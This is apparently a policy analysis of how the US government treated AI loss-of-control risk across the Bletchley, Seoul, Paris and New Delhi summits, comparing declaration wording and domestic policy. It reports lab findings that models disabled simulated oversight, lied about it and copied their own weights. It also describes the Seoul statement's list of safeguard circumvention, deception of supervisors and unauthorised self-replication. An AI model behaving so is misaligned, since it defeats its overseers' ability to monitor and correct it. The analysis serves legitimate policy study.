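# US executive branch positions on AI loss of control at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits

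## The summits, their declarations and the meaning of loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human control or oversight and people cannot readily regain it. Governments discussed the risk together in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park. Three more summits followed, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each ended with a written text that countries could endorse.

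The US executive branch endorsed the texts from the Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi summits and refused the one from Paris. Of the four, only the Bletchley and Seoul texts list a failure of control among the risks of advanced AI. Because the United States endorsed texts both with and without that language, and the text it refused also lacked it, its signatures alone do not show what the government thought of the risk. Comparing its summit positions with its domestic orders, strategies and agency documents is the way to find out whether American diplomacy followed American policy.

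| Summit | Host | Date | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 | Endorsed |
| AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the United Kingdom as co-chair | 21–22 May 2024 | Endorsed |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | France | 10–11 February 2025 | Refused |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India | 16–21 February 2026 | Endorsed |

### How a summit text comes about

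The host government drafts the summit declaration, officials from other countries negotiate over it, and the host publishes the result with a list of countries. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) says that two representatives of the British Prime Minister opened talks with other governments in early September 2023, two months before the Bletchley meeting. The drafting of the Paris statement is better documented, because the European Union had to clear its position with its member states. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, showed national officials drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and invited written comments. The Commission gave them the final version, with changes that reflected those comments, on 4 February, six days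 before the summit opened. Member states finished voting on the evening of 6 February, all in favour, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025). American officials presumably saw drafts on a similar timetable, but the EU papers cover only the EU's side.

Wording that comes out of such a process can't be attributed to any single government. A country's endorsement shows that it found every sentence acceptable, but not that it wanted any particular one.

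The host also chooses the summit's theme, which shapes much of the declaration's content. The British limited Bletchley largely to the most advanced systems and to two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control, and left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other forums. France widened the Paris agenda to five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. India built the New Delhi declaration around seven pillars, or "chakras", including human capital and broader access to AI (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026). Loss of control may therefore be missing from the later texts more because of the hosts' choice of theme than because of any American objection.

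A country endorses or signs a summit text (the two verbs mean the same thing here) by letting its name appear in the accompanying list. This creates no legal duty. The EU's papers class the Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument", and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the Indian text in the same terms.

Countries can join a declaration after the summit ends. New Zealand joined the Bletchley commitment in October 2024, almost a year after the summit, according to a note in the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The draft of the New Delhi text in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) still had the word "number" in brackets in place of the count of countries. The final declaration came out late on a Saturday, a day after most people expected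 it. Fortune reported a total of 88 countries and international organisations, Global Government Forum reported 89 countries and the EU, and India's National e-Governance Division announced further additions in *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

A single summit can also produce separate texts from leaders and ministers. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit day 1 and 2 programme* (2024) lists a leaders' session on 21 May and a ministers' session the next day. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement. The United States is on both lists, but the detailed language about risk is in the ministers' statement.

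The summit texts concern civil uses of AI. The Paris statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), opens with a note that limits it to "civil applications and use of AI only", in line with earlier summits. The earlier texts are less explicit. The Bletchley Declaration has no such clause, but the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes military use as "not the main subject of discussion" and welcomes a separate series of meetings on it. In Seoul, ministers accepted a role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, which leaves out systems that armed forces build for themselves. The summits use "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day.

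### Who speaks for the United States

Several offices speak for the executive branch, with different degrees of authority. The President issues executive orders, which direct federal agencies. Vice President Kamala Harris represented the country at Bletchley, and Vice President JD Vance did so in Paris. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the President and coordinates AI policy across the government. The Commerce Department tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government set up after Bletchley as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) and renamed in June 2025. The State Department conducts diplomacy. At a conference in The Hague, its Under Secretary for Arms Control, Bonnie Jenkins, invited other countries to join the United States in setting norms for military AI, as the IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of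 AI in the military* reported.

Congress and the states are outside the executive branch, but the clearest American legal reference to loss of control is in a state law, California's Senate Bill 53. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the bill counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier AI must identify and report. It does not show what the President or the Commerce Department thinks.

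### The definition in the International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments agreed to support an independent scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The report became the *International AI Safety Report*. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control scenarios as those in which one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Both conditions must hold, so a software agent that starts deleting a company's files would not count if an engineer shuts it down.

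Loss of control would require three things. The system would need the capabilities to plan and act over long periods, deceive people, recognise when it is being tested, evade monitoring and perhaps copy itself to other machines. It would also need the propensity, or unprompted tendency, to use those capabilities against human intentions. Finally, people would have to deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. An agent with access to cloud computing can create new computing resources for itself, which a customer service chatbot cannot. Governments can take an interest in one of these elements and ignore another. An agency may closely test what a model could do for an attacker but have no view about what the model tends to do when no attacker is involved.

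Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others argue that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. Most of those signs came from laboratories. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, researchers gave a model what they presented as its own code and weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model responds), and the model copied them to new servers. So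 at each of the four summits, governments were deciding whether to name a risk that was supported by experiments and argument but had not yet caused a disaster.

Other bodies set the threshold differently. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). This is a lower threshold, because people could lose the ability to modify a model and later recover it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* found no common, workable definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul statements contain the words "loss of control", though both describe versions of it, so relevant passages have to be identified by the kind of failure they describe.

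### Neighbouring ideas

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system behaves as its developers or users intend, and misalignment is a failure to do so. Misalignment often arises in training. Researchers trained one agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that fitted its training but was not the one they intended. Bengio and colleagues treat misalignment as making loss of control more likely, but either can occur without the other. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and hack them. Nobody had intended such output, so the chatbot was misaligned, but it remained under its developer's control.

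Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The British introduction to the Bletchley summit gives the example of a "bad actor" who gets help from AI with a biological or cyber attack. A more everyday example is a fraudster who clones an executive's voice to make a company transfer money. In both cases the system does what its user wants. Misuse and loss of control can overlap, since Bengio and colleagues count a person deliberately instructing an AI system to escape control among the possible routes to loss of control. In reading government texts, it is more useful to reserve "loss of control" for failures that start in the system, because a government can worry about malicious people without worrying about the system itself.

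Ordinary malfunction is more closely related to loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report* classifies as a malfunction, alongside reliability problems. A chatbot malfunctions when it invents a court precedent that ends up in a lawyer's brief. The damage can be serious, but the lawyer can check the citation, withdraw the brief and stop using the tool. Loss of control begins when that kind of correction no longer works.

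"Human control" also has an older meaning in arms control, the one most likely to mislead readers of summit documents. There, the question is how much human judgement must stand behind the use of force. Autonomous weapon systems are commonly understood as weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without human intervention (Palayer and Bruun 2025, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for "a responsible human chain of command and control". A missile that chooses its own target exactly as its commanders intended raises the weapons question because no human approves the strike, but it has not escaped its commanders. The Paris summit produced a separate declaration on keeping human control in AI-enabled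 weapons, which HCSS's *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky* lists beside the main statement. That declaration does not put loss of control, in the sense used in the *International AI Safety Report*, on the Paris agenda.

### A scale for reading the texts

Summit declarations and American policy documents can be graded by which of these dangers they name:

- **(a)** a failure of control that starts in the system, such as a model that evades supervision, resists shutdown or copies itself without permission;
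- **(b)** misalignment, a mismatch between what a system does or tends to do and what people intend;
- **(c)** misuse only;
- **(d)** none of these.

A text can meet both (a) and (b). Discussing misuse as well doesn't change that, because (c) is only for texts in which malicious people are the sole source of danger. The Bletchley phrase "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" is an obvious candidate for both (a) and (b).

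Many AI texts recommend "human oversight" alongside fairness and privacy. This does not count, because it is a principle for using AI well and does not suggest that a system might evade its overseers. General references to "safety" or "trustworthy AI" stay at (d), as does a text that only welcomes a scientific report on these risks without naming any of them. Language about human control of weapons does not reach (a) either. The grades depend on what a text names, regardless of the space or force it gives the point, so a subordinate clause and a full paragraph can score the same. A (d) is also weak evidence of a government's beliefs, particularly when another government drafted the text.

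## The Bletchley Declaration, November 2023

The Bletchley Declaration addresses the dangers of the most advanced AI in its fourth paragraph, and covers loss of control in half a sentence. The first three paragraphs are more general and discuss the benefits of AI and concerns such as fairness, privacy, bias and "appropriate human oversight". A general principle such as human oversight does not count towards the declaration's grade, which depends on the fourth paragraph and a later appeal to developers.

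### The paragraph on frontier AI

The paragraph opens by defining frontier AI as the most advanced general-purpose models, plus some "narrow" systems, built for a single task, whose capabilities could cause harm. Governments did not set a threshold for computing power or test scores, so each could decide which models qualified. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed two days before the summit opened, did use computing power to determine which models companies must report, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS.

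The Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, states that "substantial risks may arise" from "potential intentional misuse" or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase refers to control problems that nobody means to cause, and it links them to a mismatch between what a system does and what people want from it.

The link is loose, however, because "relating to" could cover both a model that pursues a goal its developers never gave it and one that merely misreads an instruction. The sentence also does not describe what an uncontrolled system would do, such as deceiving people, resisting shutdown or copying itself. On the scale in the previous section, it clearly reaches (b), misalignment. It reaches (a), a failure of control that starts in the system, only because that is the most natural meaning of "issues of control" once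 malicious users are set aside.

The governments then explained this in part by saying that people do not fully understand these models' capabilities and so cannot easily predict them. Apart from the word "alignment", the declaration's paragraph does not cover what models tend to do unprompted, so a government that doubted models had any such tendencies could still accept it.

The declaration singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology for special concern, followed by the amplification of risks such as disinformation. As worded, the concern covers control as well as misuse, although misuse is the familiar worry in these fields because a model might help someone break into a network or design a pathogen. A control failure could also happen in cybersecurity, for instance if a software agent broke into other computers to copy itself, but the declaration gives no such example.

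The strongest language comes near the end of the paragraph, where the governments saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They therefore accepted that there could be a catastrophe that nobody intended. This is the closest they came to describing loss of control as a grave danger, although "unintentional" harm also includes ordinary accidents.

The declaration mentions control again three paragraphs later. The governments said that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". Control is therefore one of the few things that developers should specifically try to prevent. But the governments only encouraged this transparency, which need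 only be "context-appropriate". The declaration doesn't require developers to report anything, and it sets no level of danger at which they should stop.

The words "extinction", "existential" and "takeover" do not appear in the declaration. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who regards extinction as a real possibility, thought the paragraph was about as good as such a text was going to get. In *On the UK Summit* (2023), he wrote that "catastrophic" was not as good as "existential" but "will have to do".

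### How the control wording changed

Britain had circulated to attendees an earlier draft, dated 16 October, that was blunter than the final declaration. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted from this draft. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October.

| Draft of 16 October | Final declaration |
|---|---|
| "The most significant of these risks arise from" misuse or issues of control | "Substantial risks may arise from" misuse or issues of control |
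| "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |

The draft clause on control clearly meets (a), since it describes systems that act to weaken human control. The final version drops that behavior and describes the risk as a mismatch with human intentions, which a government that finds talk of power-seeking software far-fetched would find much easier to accept. The negotiators also made the risk sound less certain ("may arise") and stopped calling misuse and control the most significant risks at the frontier. They removed the word "dangerous" from the entire text but kept the possibility of catastrophe.

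The framing was almost certainly British. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a pre-summit scoping paper, puts misuse first and loss of control second, as the declaration later did. It connects loss of control to systems that "we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". The final text makes the same connection but omits "values", perhaps because a group that included China, Saudi Arabia and the United States would have struggled to agree on whose values were meant. The draft's more vivid clause also seems to have come from British material. Rappler, a Philippine news site, reported a nearly identical phrase in a British discussion paper on frontier AI, which treated the scenario as hypothetical.

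The public record doesn't show who asked for the softer wording, or whether the United States shaped the control clause or simply accepted it. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the European Commission wanted a process for international collaboration and an approach consistent with the EU's own legislation, including its attention to advanced systems escaping control. They reported no American requests. Mowshowitz complained that negotiators had softened the language on the issues that mattered most, but did not blame any country.

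There is better evidence of American influence on who attended. Critics feared that the British guest list would favour industry, and Vice President Harris's office helped to get civil society leaders invited, according to an anonymous source familiar with the effort quoted in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). The article also described differing British and American priorities. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had warned in a speech of an extreme, though unlikely, case in which "humanity could lose control of AI completely", while the White House was concentrating on bias, job losses and national security.

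### Harris in London

Harris set out the American position in a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November, the summit's opening day (White House, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She began by warning of AI-enabled cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and "AI-formulated bio-weapons" that could endanger millions of lives. She noted that people often call these existential threats because they could endanger the existence of humanity.

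She then applied the word "existential" more broadly. She asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a woman to be threatened by an abusive partner with deepfake photographs. Her other examples were a young father wrongly imprisoned partly because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy in which people could no longer tell fact from fiction. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

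Harris called the extreme risks profound and said they demanded global action, but both of her extreme examples, the cyberattack and the weapon, involve an attacker misusing AI. Her example of a faulty healthcare algorithm is an ordinary malfunction that the insurer could correct. Although she covered a wide range of risks, she did not mention loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human control or pursues goals that people did not give it. This was one of the two risks that the British had organised the summit to discuss.

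CSIS read Harris's speech as a diplomatic version of civil society groups' criticism of the summit, that attention to hypothetical dangers was distracting policymakers from bias and dehumanised automation. PBS's *Nations pledge to work together to contain catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reported that Harris urged Britain and other countries to go further and faster.

Harris kept to this position when she reached Bletchley on 2 November. In the American Presidency Project's *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley* (2023), she said part of the American role in the meetings was "to require" that participants understand and appreciate "the full spectrum of risks". When a reporter asked about elections, she called disinformation one of most leaders' biggest concerns. Neither she nor the reporters raised loss of control.

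Some passages in the declaration fit this position, notably its third paragraph, on human rights and bias, and the reference to disinformation in the fourth. That does not show that these passages came from Harris, because many participants wanted governments to tackle present harms alongside frontier risks, according to the UK government's summary of the summit.

Harris also said she intended American domestic policies to "serve as a model for global policy", and told reporters that the President's executive order was meant as a model for other countries.

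### The US AI Safety Institute

The most lasting American contribution that week was the US AI Safety Institute, which Harris announced in her London speech. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo confirmed it at Bletchley, where she promised a formal partnership with the British institute that Sunak had announced a few days earlier. The White House fact sheet *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) presented the week's announcements as evidence of American leadership that built on the executive order.

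According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would sit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and standards, and focus on evaluating the most advanced models. It would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and would provide environments where researchers could "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts".

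The press release mentions neither loss of control nor alignment. The British said their institute's work would range from social harms such as bias to "the most extreme risks of all", including loss of control. The contrast may reflect different priorities, but a press release is a poor guide to what an agency will later test, and "emerging AI risks" could include almost anything.

On 2 November the United States also joined a smaller group that backed government testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China had endorsed the declaration the day before but is not on this list. The governments agreed to develop public-sector testing, depending on their circumstances, and the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. These commitments were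 still voluntary, though more concrete than anything in the declaration.

### The closed session on loss of control

Most of the first day took place in roundtables, and Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information, chaired the one on "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI". The organisers kept reporters out, as Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit: Day one review* noted, so the main public account is a half-page of points that officials drew up with the chairs, published in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

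According to those points, the AI systems of 2023 were relatively easy to control. They needed a person to prompt them, generally failed to plan over time towards a goal, and could do little in the physical world. Future models would probably improve in all three areas, and without adequate supervision might consider actions their developers had not anticipated. The group was unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that would "substantially evade human oversight and control". It also found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI that was misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled.

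The participants also raised the possibility of greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", while safety research continued. They thought there were some decisions that people should never hand to an AI system, and that developers needed to test models rigorously in secure settings. Both the diagnosis and the remedies went well beyond the declaration that governments agreed the same day. The word "existential", evidently acceptable in the discussion, does not appear in the declaration.

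None of this can be attributed to the United States. The summary names only the chair and does not link any view to a country, and the British government published it as chair of the summit, not as government policy. Harris cannot have attended the session, because Green (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*, records that she travelled to Bletchley the next morning. Raimondo was at the summit on the first day, and City A.M.'s *'Doom mongering' Bletchley Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope* lists her among the opening speakers. But the risk sessions appear to have run in parallel, and there is no published attendance list to show which one she joined or whether another American official attended Teo's.

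The summaries of the second day, also published under the title *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), cover priorities to 2028, disinformation and deepfakes, and uses of AI in public services, but do not mention loss of control. Harris attended two sessions that day but did not tell reporters which ones. No published record of the summit shows an American official speaking about the risk of loss of control.

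### What the endorsement meant

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, took the American endorsement as a statement of belief. In *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration's Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, he argued that governments, "especially the United States", had legitimised the idea that AI threatens human existence, and that this would damage support for useful applications. He was struck that Harris had spoken of "existential threats" without the caveats that even Sunak had offered.

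The declaration gives this reading some support, since its signatories accepted that unintended harm could be catastrophic. But Castro's evidence from Harris is weaker than it looks, because the words he quoted, with a gap in the middle, refer in the transcript to cyberattacks and biological weapons. They show that she took extreme misuse seriously, but not whether she thought people might lose control of AI.

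Mowshowitz offers the opposite reading, arguing that such declarations "are designed to paper over differences" and that the ease with which everyone could agree to this one showed as much. The list of countries supports his view. Under the heading "The countries represented were", it names 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia. Every government that attended agreed to the text, so a country's presence on the list is far less informative than its absence would have been.

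The participants also seem to have avoided subjects on which Washington and Beijing were likely to disagree. CSIS observed that the discussion of cybersecurity at Bletchley seemed limited to threats from non-state actors, whereas much of the concern in Washington about AI and cybersecurity was about China itself. The declaration likewise mentions "intentional misuse" without identifying who might misuse AI. If the negotiators chose that wording to avoid a dispute, they probably left the control clause vague for the same reason.

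China was not necessarily the obstacle to stronger language on control. Around the time of the summit, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including the prominent Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, warned in a joint statement that future systems might "escape human control altogether". They did not speak for the Chinese government, but their statement shows that the idea was respectable in China. The pressure for weaker language could equally have come from Europe, the US government, or British officials who wanted many signatories.

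The American evidence better fits the reading that the declaration's weak wording made it easy to sign. The United States had no reason to refuse a hedged half-sentence in a British text, and its officials spent the week talking about other dangers. But ease of agreement can't fully explain American policy, because just over six months later, in Seoul, the United States endorsed a much more explicit description of the same risk.

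## The Seoul statements and company commitments, May 2024

The statement that ministers adopted in Seoul on 22 May 2024 describes loss of control more explicitly than any other summit text the United States has endorsed. The two-day summit also produced three other documents, which are easy to confuse because leaders, ministers and companies each agreed to something different. The table shows their grades on the scale set out earlier, where (a) is a failure of control that starts in the system, (b) is misalignment, (c) is misuse only and (d) is none of these.

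| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of ten countries, including the United States, and the EU | (d) |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, an annex to the Declaration | 21 May | The same leaders | (d) |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies | (c) |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries, including the United States, and the EU | (a) and (b) |

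According to eNCA's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit*, the Seoul AI Business Pledge was a separate promise to develop AI responsibly, made by a group of technology companies that included Samsung and IBM. Samsung and IBM also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

### What the leaders agreed

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak co-chaired the leaders' online meeting on 21 May. Harris represented the United States (The Washington Times, 2024). South Korea had added innovation and inclusivity to Bletchley's safety agenda, and CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) saw some merit in the complaint that the extra topics diluted the focus on safety.

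The dilution is visible in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity interrelated goals, supported the creation of more AI safety institutes, and promised to address "the broad range of risks from AI" without naming any of them. A government could have signed it without accepting that loss of control was a real risk.

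The annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), concerns how governments should study risks. The leaders suggested that their institutes might share information about models, monitor safety incidents and build evaluations together. They named no particular danger here either. The annex mattered more in practice than the Declaration because it set out the leaders' ambition to build an international network of these institutes, which the United States went on to lead.

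### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the summit's first day. Nine of the 16 companies that signed were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China (Zhipu).

Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on "severe risks" before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how it chose them, and give examples of models that would cross them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep a risk below its threshold. This was a stronger promise than any that governments made in Seoul, although each company would choose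 its own thresholds and no one could enforce them.

The commitments do not mention loss of control. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), does not contain the words "oversight", "deception" or "misalignment". "Controls" appears once, for security measures that protect a company's unreleased model weights from theft. Of the dangers on the scale, the companies named only misuse, when they agreed to consider "foreseeable use and misuse", so (c) fits best. The British government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* also gives misuse by "bad actors" as its example of what the frameworks would measure.

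A company could still have included loss of control in its framework, because the commitments leave "severe risks" undefined. The companies also said they would take advice on their thresholds from trusted bodies, including their home governments "as appropriate". Nine of the companies were based in the US, so American officials could have raised the issue if consulted.

In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders "welcome" their own Statement of Intent but only "note" the companies' commitments. In diplomatic drafting, to note a document is to acknowledge that it exists without approving its contents. The ministers did not mention the commitments. The American signature on the government texts therefore doesn't make the companies' commitments an American position.

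More organisations joined the commitments by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Critics thought from the start that voluntary promises were too weak. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. The commitments' later record gives the critics some support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the frameworks of twelve developers, found the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already used by its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median score.

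### The Ministerial Statement on weapons and on oversight

Ministers met in person in Seoul on 22 May. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists the United States and China among the governments present but does not name the American delegate. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, took part in the discussions but is not listed among the countries that adopted the statement. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) confirmed that China was not part of the agreement.

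Neither the British hosts nor the Japanese ministry explained China's absence. It may have freed the others to write more plainly about control, but there is little public evidence for that. India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all signed, so the group was still diverse.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) opens its safety section with a call to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks". Harris had used almost the same phrase in London and at Bletchley. The similarity may reflect American influence, or the phrase may have become common by then.

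The ministers then described two severe risks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 1.3 covers models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors", such as terrorist groups, criminals or individuals, in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The ministers tied this risk to existing law, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. This is a misuse risk because it depends on a person who wants a weapon. The paragraph does not mention cyberattacks, which governments had singled out at Bletchley.

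In paragraph 1.4 the ministers recognised that "such severe risks" could also come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They therefore gave evasion the same degree of severity as help with a chemical weapon. They listed three ways in which it could happen:

- **Safeguard circumvention.** A model gets round the measures meant to restrain it, for example by disabling the software that records its actions.
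- **Manipulation and deception.** A model misleads the people who supervise it, perhaps by reporting that a test succeeded when it failed.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation.** Researchers who test models use this term for a system that can copy itself to other machines and adjust to obstacles in order to keep running.

The ministers limited the last of these to replication "without explicit human approval or permission", which helps to separate failures that start in the system from misuse. A criminal who orders a model to spread across stolen servers has given it permission, and the danger comes mainly from the criminal.

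The paragraph also refers to "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of models with highly advanced agentic capabilities, meaning they can carry out long tasks with little supervision. The statement therefore reaches both (a) and (b) on the scale without the interpretation that the Bletchley wording requires.

The ministers' statement has two weaknesses. It addressed systems evading oversight but not whether people could regain control, which is the other half of loss of control. And the only safeguard it suggested, "the capacity for meaningful human oversight", is a somewhat circular answer to systems that evade oversight.

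The ministers were also less sure of their evidence about evasion than about weapons. They called for more empirical data on agentic models but made no similar request in paragraph 1.3, on weapons. Their caution was reasonable in 2024, and they still called the risk of evasion potentially severe.

### Why "propensity" matters

The ministers mentioned propensity, meaning what a model tends to do unprompted, in connection with evading oversight but not with weapons. The difference makes sense because a terrorist who asks for help with a pathogen supplies the intention, so it is enough to know whether the model can help. With evasion there may be no malicious person, so the question is whether the model would do something nobody wanted.

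Capability and propensity require different tests. To measure capability, a researcher can tell a model to copy itself out of a sealed computer and see whether it succeeds. To measure propensity, the researcher gives the model an ordinary task that leaves it an opportunity to copy itself and watches whether it does. The second test is harder to interpret because behaviour may change with small differences in the task, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual.

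The word also commits a government to the more contested idea that a model can have tendencies of its own. Someone can accept that AI is dangerous in the wrong hands and still regard it as a passive tool. Governments could sign the Bletchley declaration without settling that disagreement, but in Seoul the United States and the other signatories accepted that a model's own tendencies could pose a severe risk.

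The ministers wrote "capability or propensity", so an agency could test only what models are able to do and still claim to be following the statement. But in paragraph 1.2 they listed propensities among their criteria for assessing any frontier model, alongside capabilities and "deployment contexts", meaning where and how people use the model. These criteria match the *International AI Safety Report*'s three elements of capability, propensity and opportunity. The companies' commitments of the day before mention capabilities and deployment contexts but not propensities.

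### From Bletchley to Seoul

Set beside the half-sentence on control in the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul wording is more specific on almost every point.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of control | "unintended issues of control" | "to evade human oversight" |
| Role of the system | "relating to alignment with human intent" | "capability or propensity"; "misalignment" |
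| How it could happen | No example | Circumventing safeguards, deceiving people, replicating without permission |
| Misuse | "potential intentional misuse" | Helping non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons |
| Certainty | Risks "may arise" | Risks "could be posed" |
| Gravity | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks" |
| Next step | Encourage developers to be open about their plans | Governments to help identify thresholds |

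"Issues of control" could mean almost any malfunction, whereas "evade" describes something a system does. The word restores part of what negotiators had removed before Bletchley from the British draft, which warned that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence". The Seoul ministers chose language that was easier to defend, because "propensity" refers to a tendency that researchers can measure, and a government can accept it without deciding whether software can "seek" anything.

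The Seoul ministers' statement was about as tentative as the Bletchley Declaration, using "could be posed" where the earlier text used "may arise". It described the potential harm in milder terms, without the word "catastrophic". This was partly offset by its treatment of evasion of human oversight as a severe risk in its own right, whereas the Bletchley text had covered misuse and control in a single sentence.

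The record does not show which government wanted the new language. The programme called for ministers to draw on the interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published just before the summit.

### The promise of thresholds

The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks of a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France.

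A threshold here is an agreed point at which a risk counts as severe unless someone reduces it. For weapons, it might depend on how much further a novice gets with a model's help. For evasion, it might depend on whether a model can copy itself out of a secured computer, or how often it deceives its supervisors in tests. The ministers gave no such numbers or tests.

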